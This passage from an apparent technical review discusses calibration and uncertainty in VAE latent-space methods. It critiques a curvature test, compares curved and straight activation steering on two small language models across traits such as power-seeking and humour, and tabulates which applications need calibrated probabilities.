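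They used an ensemble of VAEs only to support this argument. They trained the VAEs on activations, averaged the pull-back metrics of the decoders, and divided the shortest-path distance between two latent points by the straight-line distance. They found ratios well above 1 and took them as evidence against a flat geometry.

This test does not establish curvature, because the two distances have different units. If a decoder is the linear function x = 3z, its surface is flat, but the shortest path measured through the decoder is three times the latent distance. A fair comparison would divide the length of the shortest path by the straight-line distance between the decoded activations. The VAEs also appear to have separate encoders. If so, averaging their metrics at one latent point mixes unrelated regions.

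The steering uses kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation among products of up to two or three activation values. The method projects an activation onto 20 of these components, moves it along the difference between the two class averages, and maps it back to an activation. It then adds back the part of the original that the components did not capture. A straight step among the components becomes a curved path among the activations, whose direction depends on the starting point.

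Raval and colleagues compared this with straight-line steering on two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The table shows the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing an answer that matches a behaviour. It also shows the increase in a trait score out of 100 that another language model assigned.

| | Llama, curved | Llama, straight | Phi, curved | Phi, straight |
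|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Rudeness (score) | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Humour (score) | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Sadness (score) | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement (score) | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |

Curved steering had the larger effect in ten of the 16 comparisons, straight steering had the larger effect in five, and they tied in one. Curved steering had a clear advantage for the multiple-choice behaviours, but on Llama straight steering did much better for humour and rudeness. The scores measure how strongly a trait appears, not whether the answers remain sensible.

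None of these results tests the uncertainty term. The steering does not use the ensemble, and Raval and colleagues did not compare steering with and without a penalty for decoder disagreement. Their experiments on artificial spheres varied the curvature but not the uncertainty. Curved steering stayed closer to the data when curvature was high, which supports using curved paths but not any particular estimate of uncertainty.

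### Which uses need calibrated probabilities

A stated false discovery rate is reliable only if the probabilities behind it are calibrated, but a laboratory that can test only 20 genes just needs a good ranking of genes. In the simulation by Lopez and colleagues, the ranking was more reliable than the stated rate.

*GenVoid* (Mondal, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) locates hidden cavities in solid parts from measurements of how the surface deforms under load. An encoder turns these measurements into a Gaussian over z. Each draw gives a starting guess for the cavities, which an optimiser adjusts until the simulated deformation matches the measurements. Repeating this for many draws gives a probability of a cavity at each location. If the Gaussian is too narrow, the reconstructions may all agree, giving probabilities near 0 or 1 even where a deep cavity would barely affect the surface. The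 optimisation also changes the distribution of the draws, so even an exact posterior over z would not guarantee correct probabilities.

| Use | Uncertainty involved | What it has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Gene lists with a stated error rate | Probability that each gene differs | Calibrated probabilities |
| Maps of hidden cavities | Probability of a cavity at each location | Calibrated probabilities |
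| Choosing a fixed number of genes to test | The same gene probabilities | The ranking of the genes |
| Molecule search | Disagreement among decoders | The ranking of latent regions, with a tuned penalty |
| Distances between proteins | Decoder uncertainty between branches | The ranking of regions, and enough contrast to block shortcuts |
| Curved steering of language models | None in the steering step | Not applicable |

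Shortest paths through a latent space of proteins depend on the size of the uncertainty estimates as well as their ranking, because both uncertainty and real differences between sequences affect a path's length. Doubling every uncertainty leaves the ranking of the regions unchanged, but it can move a shortest path from the gap between two branches to a route through known proteins. A molecule search can compensate for uncertainties that are too small by adjusting λ, the weight on its uncertainty penalty, but the Fisher–Rao metric has no such weight.
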